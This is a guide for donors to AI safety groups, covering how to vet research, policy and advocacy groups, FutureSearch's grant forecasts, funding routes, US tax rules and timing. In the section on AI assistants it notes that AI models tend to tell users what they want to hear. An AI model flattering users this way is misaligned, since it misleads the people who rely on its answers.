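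| Who has used your work? | "Two university groups reran our code. One found a mistake, and we corrected the paper." | "People at all the top companies follow us." |
| Which good researcher thinks you're wrong? | A name, and a version of the criticism that this person would accept | "Nobody serious disagrees." |
| What if a developer does this first? | "We'd test its method on other companies' models." | "They don't care about safety." |

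For a policy research group:

| Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision could this change? | "The regulator has to publish guidance in June, and the person writing it asked for our draft." | "Policymakers need to understand AI." |
| When did you last reach a conclusion your main funder disliked? | The title of a report, and what the funder said about it | "Our funders share our values." |
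| What would the rule cost, and who would pay? | An estimate, with the name of a critic who thinks it too low | "Safety is priceless." |

For an advocacy group:

| Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did you do on this bill that nobody else did? | "We found the Republican co-sponsor. Her chief of staff will confirm it." | "We got the bill passed." |
| What will your opponents do next? | "They'll try to exempt smaller developers, so we've prepared a compromise." | "The public is on our side." |
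| Which tactic have you given up? | "Form letters. Staff told us they had stopped reading them." | "We've stuck to our plan from the start." |

The last two questions for advocates draw on an essay by Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2011). They argue that tactics stop working as opponents adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls, for example, worked until everybody did it. They advise funders to judge the advocates rather than a single campaign, by looking at how well an organisation interprets events and changes course. They also suggest asking its peers whom they listen to and trust. Competitors may be too harsh and friends too generous, so the donor should ask some of each.

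Several warning signs apply to all three kinds of group:

- The website lists famous advisers but little finished work. Advisers may have lent their names and done nothing else.
- No outcome could count against the group. If developers adopt its idea, it takes the credit, and if they don't, it says the world wasn't ready.
- The group claims a shared victory as its own. Teles and Schmitt say that no successful advocacy effort is the work of one organisation.
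- An "independent" evaluation comes from people who work with the group.
- The appeal is out of date. In July 2026, Apart Research's proposal still warned of funding that would expire in mid-2025, although the group was operating with about four staff.

An organization may have left a web page out of date through carelessness, and a donor can usually find out with a short email. Claiming sole credit for a law is harder to excuse, because the people making the claim know who else worked on it.

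### FutureSearch's forecasts

Some of these questions can be answered with probabilities. FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, did this for 18 AI safety proposals open on 31 July 2026. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* describes how the tool estimated each group's chance of reaching a specific outcome by the end of 2028 if a donor gave nothing, part of the remaining funding goal, or all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

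Every outcome followed the same template, in which a named outsider had to take a publicly documented action that required significant resources and relied on work the group produced after 1 August 2026. FutureSearch chose adoption because impact is hard to measure, and left out projects that didn't fit the template, such as community spaces.

The forecast for no gift doesn't assume that the group has no money, because other donors may step in. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a post by a FutureSearch employee, explains that donors tend to pick promising groups, so groups that receive large gifts would do better than average even if the money changed nothing. The tool is therefore designed to estimate only the effect of the gift itself.

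| Group | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Amount sought | Chance with no gift | Chance if fully funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 sitting parliamentarians from outside the US on its public statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% |
| Evitable | Two national politicians or civil-society groups join or cite its campaigns | $1.49 million | 57% | 83% |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Two outside publications build on its new research | $400,000 | 38% | 55% |
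| Transluce | Two developers or safety institutes document using its tools in official tests | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |
| Forethought | Two official policy documents cite its new research as a basis for action | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% |
| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its public letter | $450,000 | 7% | 15% |
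| Timaeus | Two unaffiliated safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% |

With no gift, 16 of the 18 groups had less than a 50% chance, and nine were still below 50% when fully funded. The strict criteria explain much of this. FutureSearch notes that many developers and institutes already use Transluce's tools privately, but official test reports usually name partner organisations rather than software. The AI Futures Project's best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027*, doesn't count because it came out before the cut-off date. ControlAI claims more than 125 supporters in the UK and more than 30 in Canada, but only about 120 to 130 of them qualified, partly because the criteria exclude members of devolved legislatures.

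A low forecast therefore doesn't mean a group's work is poor, and a government citation is an imperfect sign of good work. An official may cite a paper to support a decision already made, or use an idea without saying where it came from. Journalism appears in official proceedings fairly often, which helps explain Tarbell's 78%, but two citations of news stories might matter less than one developer quietly fixing a dangerous model. If donors paid for citations, groups would start writing whatever officials like to cite.

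How much a gift raises the chance of success is more useful to a donor than the overall chance, but only when considered alongside the size of the gift. A full $1 million for ControlAI adds 31 percentage points, or about $3.2 million per additional success. The first $250,000 adds 15 of those points, or about $1.7 million per success. The donor still has to decide whether a list of 250 parliamentarians is worth that much. A $50,000 gift to AI Safety Camp adds ten points, but the two groups' outcomes are too different to compare the groups on these figures alone.

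The reasons behind a small gain can be more useful to a donor than the number, whatever the true probability. Timaeus gains only three points because its request dates from mid-2024, before it joined Resolution and got access to far more money. The Center on Long-Term Risk gains 17 because its $400,000 appeal for new researchers and computing was still largely unfilled in late July.

Nobody will know how accurate the forecasts were until the end of 2028. FutureSearch says its tool has beaten ordinary AI agents on thousands of other questions, but it sells the tool, and those questions may have been easier than predicting what one donation will do.

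### Using an AI assistant

FutureSearch's tool ran an average of 78 searches and read 39 web pages for each proposal, at about $3 per proposal. Few donors would do that much research before giving $500. An ordinary AI assistant can also search grant databases, explain a technical abstract, draft questions for a group, and look for critics the group doesn't mention.

FutureSearch compared its tool with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three of the proposals. Claude accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters and gave it a 55% chance without a gift, compared with FutureSearch's 39%. Claude also described an evaluation of ControlAI's campaign as independent although, according to a disclaimer at the top, its authors overlapped with ControlAI's staff. The two systems roughly agreed on Transluce.

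Claude did better research than FutureSearch's tool on the GPAI Policy Lab, which wants to create ways for developers to prove how they trained a model. Claude found two facts the tool had missed. The lab's chief executive sits on a scientific panel advising on the EU's AI law, and enforcement of the relevant rules was beginning that August. Claude put the chance without a gift at 28%, while FutureSearch put it at 11%.

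The 17-point gap between the two systems is larger than the 16 points that FutureSearch expected from a gift of $2.47 million. An error that raises the funded and unfunded forecasts by the same amount would cancel out, so the estimated gain could still be accurate. But at FutureSearch's rate for the first $250,000, a $10,000 gift to ControlAI adds only about 0.6 points. Current forecasts are not precise enough for a donor to choose between two small gifts based on a difference of that size.

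Assistants are therefore better at finding evidence than at giving a verdict. A donor can ask one to list the proposal's main claims, with the source of each and any connection between that source and the group, then open the two or three pages that matter most. Withholding any preference helps, because AI models' answers tend to match what the user wants to hear. Asking a second assistant may catch some errors, but if both draw on the same fundraising page, their answers are no more independent than the copied opinions Goldman describes.

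FutureSearch's tool didn't contact the applicants, and FutureSearch warns that the tool gives little weight to red flags that barely affect the outcome. Poor financial controls, for example, should rule out a donation even though they might not stop a parliamentarian from signing a letter. A donor is more likely to learn of such problems from a former employee or an existing funder than from any website.

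### Does not understanding research favour policy?

Some donors conclude that they should fund policy work because they can't judge alignment research. Dickens reasons partly this way. In 2024, Dickens was more hopeful about policy than about research, and also felt qualified to evaluate policy groups despite having no expertise in AI. This confidence came partly from other people's track records. Policy groups that worried about their reputations had achieved poor results, and the public had responded better to talk of extinction than people with good social skills had predicted.

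Being unable to judge research doesn't by itself make policy the better choice. In an invented example, three research groups would do 10, 2 and 0 units of good with a gift, while three policy groups would do 6, 2 and −2. A donor choosing at random would do 4 units of good on average with research and 2 with policy. To do better than a random choice of research group, a donor giving to policy would have to pick the best of the three groups more than two times in three, assuming that mistakes fall evenly on the other two. Different numbers could favour policy, but whenever policy groups do less good on average, the donor has to choose among them well enough to make up the difference.

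Donors may understand a policy proposal and still be unable to check its claims, though its familiar language can make it feel easier to judge than technical work. Goldman separates statements that novices can't understand from those they understand but can't check. For most donors, "The model's reward signal is misspecified" is the first kind. "This amendment will bring two moderates on board" is the second kind, because anybody can follow it but only somebody who knows the legislators can tell whether it is true.

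Results don't make the judgement much easier. Teles and Schmitt compare the American campaigns for health care reform and for limits on carbon emissions. Both had years of work, large budgets and broad coalitions behind them, but in 2010 Congress passed health care reform and the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. They think the difference may have been mostly luck. *Evaluating Health-Coverage Advocacy* (2016) likewise found that even exceptional advocacy sometimes fails, and that there is no completely objective way to measure its effectiveness. Another article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review argues, against Teles and Schmitt, for more rigorous evaluation, but that would still require access and time that a small donor lacks.

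Policy groups also leave less public evidence than research groups. A research group can publish its code so that critics can rerun the experiment, and FAR.AI could show how often Gemini endorsed mass violence before and after Google's changes. A lobbyist's best work may be a private conversation that persuades a senator to drop a bad amendment, and describing it in public could ruin the relationship. The donor can read the resulting law but can't tell who influenced it.

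The inference is stronger for donors who know something about politics. Mowshowitz thinks the best places to give are those where the donor has local knowledge. Somebody who has worked for a legislator can judge whether a lobbying plan is realistic and can ask former colleagues about the people behind it. A software engineer may have the same advantage with a small research group. A donor with neither background can let a specialist fund choose both research and policy grants.

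Donors who think they can judge policy groups can easily test that belief before giving. They can write down what they expect three groups to achieve in the next year, with a probability for each, and ask a friend who knows nothing about AI policy to do the same. If the friend's forecasts are just as accurate, the test gives no evidence that the donor is better at judging policy groups.

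## Choosing whom to pay and in what form

Donors who can't judge research or lobbying groups can let someone else choose by giving to a pooled fund or an individual regrantor. Those with more time or better contacts can give directly to a group, and Americans can also give to political candidates. Several of the best-known funds closed in 2026, so a recommendation's date matters almost as much as its source.

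### Why older recommendations fail

In late 2024, an adviser might have recommended any of four funds to a donor. EA Funds closed one of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, in August 2026, and Longview is closing another, the Emerging Challenges Fund, after one last round of grants. Of the other two, Manifund reports that the AI Risk Mitigation Fund has announced no grants on its website and that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has no formal way to take donations. Mowshowitz didn't have time to update his long annual list of nonprofits this season, so the latest full edition is a year old.

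The Long-Term Future Fund's grantmaking shrank before the fund closed. It gave away $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it still held about $3.7 million at the end. A donor who followed 2024 advice in 2025 was giving to a fund that spent less than a quarter of what it used to.

EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that other grantmakers now run large programmes for the kinds of grant the fund used to make, and that its managers had other work they thought more valuable. Some of the grants they liked best also created legal trouble for the charity that housed the fund, because the money went to individuals, companies or work close to policy. Over time, the managers chose grants partly based on what the charity could handle. Even good managers of a pooled fund can therefore be unable to make the grants they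 think are best.

About $2.8 million of the balance is going to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to the new Transformative AI Fund. Lightcone Commons waived its fees to avoid a perceived conflict of interest. A commenter replied that the bigger conflict remains, because the field is so small that many recipients will be friends and former colleagues of the people choosing them. Donors will find this same conflict in nearly every route they can take.

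The closures also affected Giving What We Can, a nonprofit that evaluates grantmakers on donors' behalf. Since 2023 it had relied on these two funds for its advice on catastrophic risks. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that the nonprofit approached eight possible replacements in 2026 and found only one available and ready, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. It aimed to finish evaluating that fund by December and will evaluate others in early 2027.

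Until then, Giving What We Can will hold much of the money in its own pooled fund. If the nuclear fund passes, it will probably get a share of what donors have given since October. The rest will wait for the 2027 evaluations, and normal quarterly grants should resume in the second quarter. If no grantmaker passes, the research team expects to choose recipients itself after consulting experts. A December donation made because of AI could therefore go partly to nuclear policy and otherwise sit unspent for months. Better information justifies these drawbacks if the danger is a decade away, but they are serious for a donor who expects superintelligence in two or three years.

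### The funds that are open

The Transformative AI Fund is the nearest replacement for the Long-Term Future Fund. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the fund usually gives $10,000 to $150,000 to individuals, new organisations and new projects, and accepts donations of any size. It has one full-time manager, Lowe Lundin. By 1 November it had published no grants, but it had promised a first quarterly report before the end of the year.

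In *Transformative AI Fund*, Giving What We Can lists the fund but doesn't recommend it, because the 2023 evaluation of its predecessor covered a different team and a slightly different scope. The organization sees a good sign in the old managers handing over money they could have given out as grants themselves. That sign is weaker than it looks, because the old fund's head now advises the new one.

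Giving What We Can also lists Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, again without having evaluated it. The fund isn't restricted to AI, so a donor who cares only about AI should ask what share of its money goes there. Founders Pledge has explained its five AI grants from the first half of 2026 but hasn't yet reported what they achieved.

Lightcone Commons works more like a marketplace than a fund. Evaluators rank projects, donors rank evaluators or projects, and software calculates who pays for what. Lightcone Commons asks donors to join only if there is a substantial chance they will give at least $50,000 in the coming round. Those who join can read every application, and almost every evaluation, before committing any money. The founder suggests that donors spend two to three hours if they bring a trusted evaluator, about ten if they have to choose among evaluators, and about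 50 if they want to pick projects personally. Fees add 5%, so $50,000 of grants costs $52,500.

When donors want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their budgets. If a donor with $50,000 and a funder with $10 million both want a project to get $100,000, the donor pays about $500 and the funder about $99,500. This keeps the small donor from paying an unfair share, but the $500 only replaces money the funder would have paid, which the funder can then spend on its own next choice. A donor who disagrees with the large funders should therefore back an evaluator whose recommendations differ from those funders' choices.

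Evaluators earn 2% of the money donors give on their advice, or $20,000 on $1 million, so they have a reason to persuade donors as well as to make good recommendations.

The first round has finished, and Lightcone Commons had posted a report on it by mid-November. Public information may remain incomplete, because funders and evaluators can decide whether to publish their choices, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*. The second round closes in mid-December, so a new donor will probably have to wait for one of the rounds planned for 2027.

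Large rounds can also go wrong. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a similar process. In September, the chief executive of the company that runs it admitted that the 2026 round had caused confusion and delays. The company also declined to pass on some grants that evaluators had recommended. Lightcone Commons does not let funders and evaluators block each other's grants, but it may itself refuse to handle a payment.

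### Regranting and Timaeus

Manifund's regrantors are the easiest grantmakers to check because its site lists every grant. According to Manifund, 22 regrantors had given $5.1 million to 201 projects by mid-2026.

Manifund argues that one person can know only so many people and subjects, so a newcomer's first $100,000 of grants will often do more good than a professional's last $100,000. Professionals are scarce. In March, Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that there were perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world.

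The most favourable example of regranting is the early grant to Timaeus, now part of Resolution. Manifund treats the $143,000 like a stake in a start-up and calculates that it would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million. By that estimate, this one grant was worth more than the programme's entire budget of $5.2 million.

The grant shows that regrantors can reach a good group before large funders do, but the 53-fold return is much less convincing. Resolution also includes researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, so nobody knows how much of its $160 million is due to Timaeus.

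Manifund also picked the example after seeing the results. If each of the 201 projects had a 1% chance of spectacular success, regardless of who chose it, there would still be an 87% chance of at least one such success to cite in a fundraising appeal. Manifund lists several other examples, including a $7,200 grant that funded a researcher for five weeks of work on AI consciousness. He later founded an organisation that has raised more than $2 million. But Manifund found most of its examples by asking Claude to rank the regrants in retrospect.

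The full list of grants shows what a donor's money would fund. In the 2025 programme, which ran until mid-2026, regrantors made 146 grants worth about $2 million. Five regrantors gave Forethought a total of $365,000, or 18% of the money, although it was already an established group with a budget in the millions. Two gave a total of $10,000 to a musical about AI safety. Regrantors gave careful reasoning for some grants and none for others. A donor who finds one regrantor's choices much better than the rest can give to that person alone. Manifund asks donors to add 5% for its own costs.

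### Donor lotteries

A donor lottery lets one small donor act like a large one. If 100 people put in $1,000 each, the organiser draws one name, and that person decides where the whole $100,000 goes. Each entrant has a 1% chance of directing $100,000, so on average they direct $1,000, the same as if they had given alone.

In a donor lottery, only the winner has to do the research. If all 100 donors spent 50 hours each choosing projects, giving away the $100,000 would take 5,000 hours instead of 50. The winner also has enough money to join Lightcone Commons or to interest an organisation that can't spare time for a $1,000 donor.

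Entrants in a donor lottery don't need to agree with each other, because each person's chance of winning equals their share of the pot. The risk is that the winner does no more research than they would have done for $1,000. Effective altruism groups have run lotteries in past years, but a donor has to check whether one is open. Friends who want to organise their own should have a charity hold the money and take legal advice first, since gambling laws may apply. A charity that holds the pot can't give it to a political candidate.

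### The routes side by side

The times below are rough estimates, except for Lightcone Commons.

| Route | Smallest gift | Donor's time | What the public can see | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Any amount at the Transformative AI Fund, over $100,000 at Longview's private funds | Under an hour | Varies, with no grants yet from the Transformative AI Fund | Money waits unspent, or the managers leave |
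| Manifund regrantor | None stated, though Manifund has donors of $50,000 a year in mind | A few hours | Every grant, often with reasons | The regrantor funds people they already know |
| Lightcone Commons | About $50,000 | 2 to 50 hours | Whatever funders and evaluators publish | The gift pays for what a large funder wanted anyway |
| Donor lottery | The organiser decides | Minutes, or 50 hours for the winner | Usually the winner's choice | The winner does too little research |
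| Direct gift to a charity | Usually none, but ControlAI wanted at least $100,000 in spring 2026 | An hour to several days | Accounts and annual reports | The group had little room for more funding |
| 501(c)(4) | Usually none | Several days | A tax return without donors' names | Nobody can tell what the lobbying achieved |
| Candidate or PAC | Any amount up to the legal limit | Several days per race | Names of donors who give more than $200 | The candidate loses, or the rival would have voted the same way |

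Answering the vetting questions in the previous section takes up most of the time needed to make a direct gift. Gifts to lobbying groups and candidates take longer because the best evidence comes from conversations with people who work in politics.

### What a gift costs after tax

Americans who itemise their deductions face two new rules in 2026. They get no deduction for gifts up to the first 0.5% of their income, and each dollar they do deduct saves at most 35 cents in federal tax, even for people in the 37% bracket. The cost of a cash gift to a charity is therefore:

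after-tax cost = gift − (gift − 0.5% of income) × tax rate

A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3) gets no deduction for the first $25,000. Deducting the other $975,000 saves 35% of that amount in tax, or $341,250, so the gift costs the donor $658,750.

A gift to a 501(c)(4) earns no deduction, so giving $658,750 to a lobbying group costs this donor as much as giving $1 million to a charity. The lobbying group therefore has to do about 52% more good per dollar to be the better choice. Tax should still rarely decide between research and lobbying, because this difference is small compared with those in the comparison model, where one area came out five or ten times better than the other under plausible beliefs.

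The handicap can disappear for smaller gifts. A donor with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 saves no tax, because the gift is exactly 0.5% of their income. This holds only if it is their sole charitable gift of the year. If they had already given $15,000 to a university, the next $15,000 would save them $5,250.

Combining several years' gifts into one can also save tax. This donor would save $10,500 by giving $45,000 in one year, but nothing by giving $15,000 in each of three. A donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that pays out on the donor's advice, lets the donor take the deduction at once and choose recipients later. But most such funds won't pay a 501(c)(4), and none can pay a candidate. Private foundations face extra rules for grants to a 501(c)(4) and can't pay for election campaigns. Donors should therefore decide how much to spend on politics before putting money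 into a fund or foundation.

Most Americans take the standard deduction instead of itemising. From 2026 they can also deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts to charities, or $2,000 for a married couple filing jointly. At a 22% tax rate, a $1,000 gift saves the donor $220 in tax. Gifts to a donor-advised fund don't count towards this deduction.

Donors can also save tax by giving shares. Someone who sells $100,000 of shares bought for $10,000 may owe more than $21,000 in federal tax on the gain. If they have held the shares for over a year, they can instead give them to a charity, avoid that tax and usually deduct the full value. Many 501(c)(4)s also accept shares, and giving to them avoids the tax on the gain but earns no deduction. State taxes vary, so it is worth paying an accountant to check the figures before making a large gift.

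The law also limits political gifts. For the 2026 federal elections, the Federal Election Commission allowed one person to give a candidate $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, and to give an ordinary PAC $5,000 a year. The Commission adjusts the candidate limit for inflation every two years and should publish the next one on its website in early 2027. States set their own limits for state races, and some have none.

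### Donors outside the United States

Foreign citizens without a green card can't give to American candidates, PACs or super PACs at any level of government. They can give to American charities and lobbying groups but can't pay for election work, and they usually get no tax relief at home.

Giving to a charity in the donor's own country often costs less because of tax relief. In Britain, the government adds 25p to each £1 that a taxpayer gives to a registered charity through Gift Aid, and higher-rate taxpayers can claim some tax back. British charities may campaign for a change in the law if the change serves their charitable purpose, although they can't support a political party. A British donor may therefore get tax relief on advocacy that an American would have to fund through a 501(c)(4).

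Two European grantmakers on Manifund's list may suit larger donors. Astralis has a British entity and a Swedish sister foundation, and accepts money from donors who meet its gift policy. The GTR AI Safety Fund belongs to a German nonprofit. In September 2026, the nonprofit's co-founder Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. The fund has no donation page but invites other funders to contact it. Neither grantmaker publishes a minimum donation, and Astralis doesn't publish its yearly totals.

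### Giving now or waiting

Money given now may do more good than money given later, because many new donors are about to arrive. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) made this argument. Its author normally gives away half of each year's income, and was considering using savings to give more before Anthropic's employees became rich. At the time, a prediction market forecast that the company would list in June 2027, and the valuation under discussion was $300 billion. Anthropic listed seven months earlier, at five times that valuation. Most employees still can't sell their shares until spring 2027, so a gift in December 2026 would arrive before much of their money does.

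Under the logarithmic rule from the comparison model, a donor can estimate what waiting a year would do:

value of waiting = (1 + investment return) × improvement in the choice ÷ growth in other people's funding

Suppose savings earn 5%, another year of evidence would make the donor's choice 25% better, and funding for the area doubles. Waiting then does 1.05 × 1.25 ÷ 2 = 0.66 times as much good as giving now, so giving now is better. If funding grows by only 20%, the result is 1.09, and waiting is slightly better.

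A comment under *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* points out that the new money will favour some causes over others. Anthropic shareholders may give generously to alignment research but much less to a campaign to halt their own company's work. The new money is therefore a weaker reason to hurry for a donor who supports such a campaign.

Pledges may also take time to reach small projects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment appeal for Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of other funders that the organization advises, some with billions to give. If there aren't enough people to assess proposals, a $30,000 project could be as short of money next year as it is now.

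A crash in AI shares would favour donors who had kept some money back. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, reports asking roughly five people familiar with the field about this possibility. One cited Claude's estimate of a 10% chance that the leading AI companies lose most of their value within two years, but would have guessed higher. At 10%, if a dollar were worth five times as much after a crash and half as much otherwise, saving it would be worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 dollars given today, so saving would be almost as good as giving now.

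Another person told Chen that safety funding might be worth much less after a crash. AI progress would presumably have slowed, so the work would be less urgent. If a dollar were then worth only twice as much as today, saving it would be worth 0.65. The possibility of a crash is therefore at most a reason to save some of the money, and only in investments that wouldn't fall along with AI shares.

Waiting a few months for specific information is easier to defend than waiting indefinitely. By spring 2027, the Transformative AI Fund should have published some grants, and Giving What We Can may have evaluated the fund. A donor who waits should write down what they are waiting for and a date by which they will give anyway.

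### Three donors

These donors are invented, and all three are American. None of them can judge technical research.

**A teacher with $1,000** thinks dangerous AI is probably more than ten years away and has no strong opinion about politics. The teacher has an hour or two to choose, so a pooled fund makes sense. Splitting such a small gift would achieve nothing, and a few months' delay matters little if dangerous AI is that far away.

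The teacher should plan to give the whole $1,000 to the Transformative AI Fund, but first put it in a savings account and set a reminder for 1 June 2027. If Giving What We Can has decided to rely on the fund by then, the teacher gives the money to it. If Giving What We Can has rejected the fund, the money goes to another AI grantmaker that passed its evaluation. If the evaluation is late, the teacher reads the fund's first reports and gives to it unless they are missing or alarming. Somebody likely to forget the reminder should give in December instead of waiting, because a decent gift is better than none.

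In June 2028, a year after giving, the teacher checks whether the fund has kept up its quarterly reports and picks five grants at random. Each should have a stated purpose and some sign that the work happened. If the reports have stopped, the teacher sends next year's gift elsewhere.

**A software engineer with $50,000** to give expects superintelligence within three years and thinks politics is too slow and too hard to influence. Given these beliefs, technical research is the better choice, and the engineer should donate the money before the end of December. With an income of $400,000 and no other charitable gifts, the engineer can deduct $48,000 of the donation at a 35% tax rate, so the gift costs $33,200 after tax.

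Lightcone Commons probably can't take a new donor in time, so the engineer uses Manifund. Of the donation, $2,500 covers Manifund's costs, and two regrantors with experience of alignment research get $23,750 each. Splitting the money makes sense because regrantors have small budgets, which Manifund proposed starting at between $50,000 and $200,000 each. Giving one regrantor the full $47,500 could nearly double their budget, and their last few grants might be much weaker than their first.

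The engineer spends about ten hours choosing the two regrantors, mainly by reading their past grants from oldest to newest. A regrantor who explains failures is a better choice than one with a single famous success. The engineer can tell the regrantors that independent replications of companies' safety results seem neglected, but should then let them decide.

A year later, the engineer lists every grant the two regrantors have made since the gift and looks up the recipients in Manifund's *Trace*, the public grant database. If most of them already had large grants when the regrantor paid, the $50,000 probably added little. If much of the money is still unspent, the engineer has a stronger reason to give elsewhere, because the gift was meant to let the regrantors act quickly.

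**An investor with $1 million** has no firm view on timing but thinks it could be five years. The investor believes companies won't use good safety techniques unless the law makes them, and that the new Congress and several states might pass such laws. Giving the full $1 million to charities would cost $658,750 on an income of $5 million. The investor keeps to that cost but moves much of the money into politics:

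| Recipient | Amount given | Cost after tax |
|---|---|---|
| Charities that help regulators test models and audit companies | $400,000 | $268,750 |
| A 501(c)(4) that lobbies for safety laws | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Candidates and one PAC for the 2028 elections | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $790,000 | $658,750 |

Because some of the money goes to politics, the recipients get $210,000 less than they would if everything went to charities. For the charitable share, the investor joins the first Lightcone Commons round of 2027 and spends about ten hours finding evaluators who know policy. A project such as training auditors for the Illinois law would suit this share. Fees take about $19,000 of the $400,000, and the table assumes that the whole $400,000 is deductible.

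The investor gives the lobbying money directly to one group, in two payments. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent only $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, so a group of that size might not be able to use $350,000 well if it came all at once. The investor pays $175,000 in January, when the new Congress meets, and tells the group that the rest depends on a review a year later. The group should be one that doesn't rely on money from Anthropic or another developer, since groups without that funding are the most likely to be short of money.

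The $40,000 stays in the bank until the 2028 races take shape. At the 2026 limits, it would cover the maximum gifts to five candidates for both the primary and the general election, plus $5,000 to a PAC. Nobody has made the fivefold estimate for political gifts for a 2028 race, so it isn't a reason to set aside more. If no candidate is clearly better on AI than the likely rival, the money goes to lobbying instead.

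In January 2028, the investor asks the lobbying group to name one thing it did on a bill that no other group was doing, and a legislator's aide who can confirm it. The investor then calls the aide. If the aide can't remember the group, the investor gives the second $175,000 to a different group.
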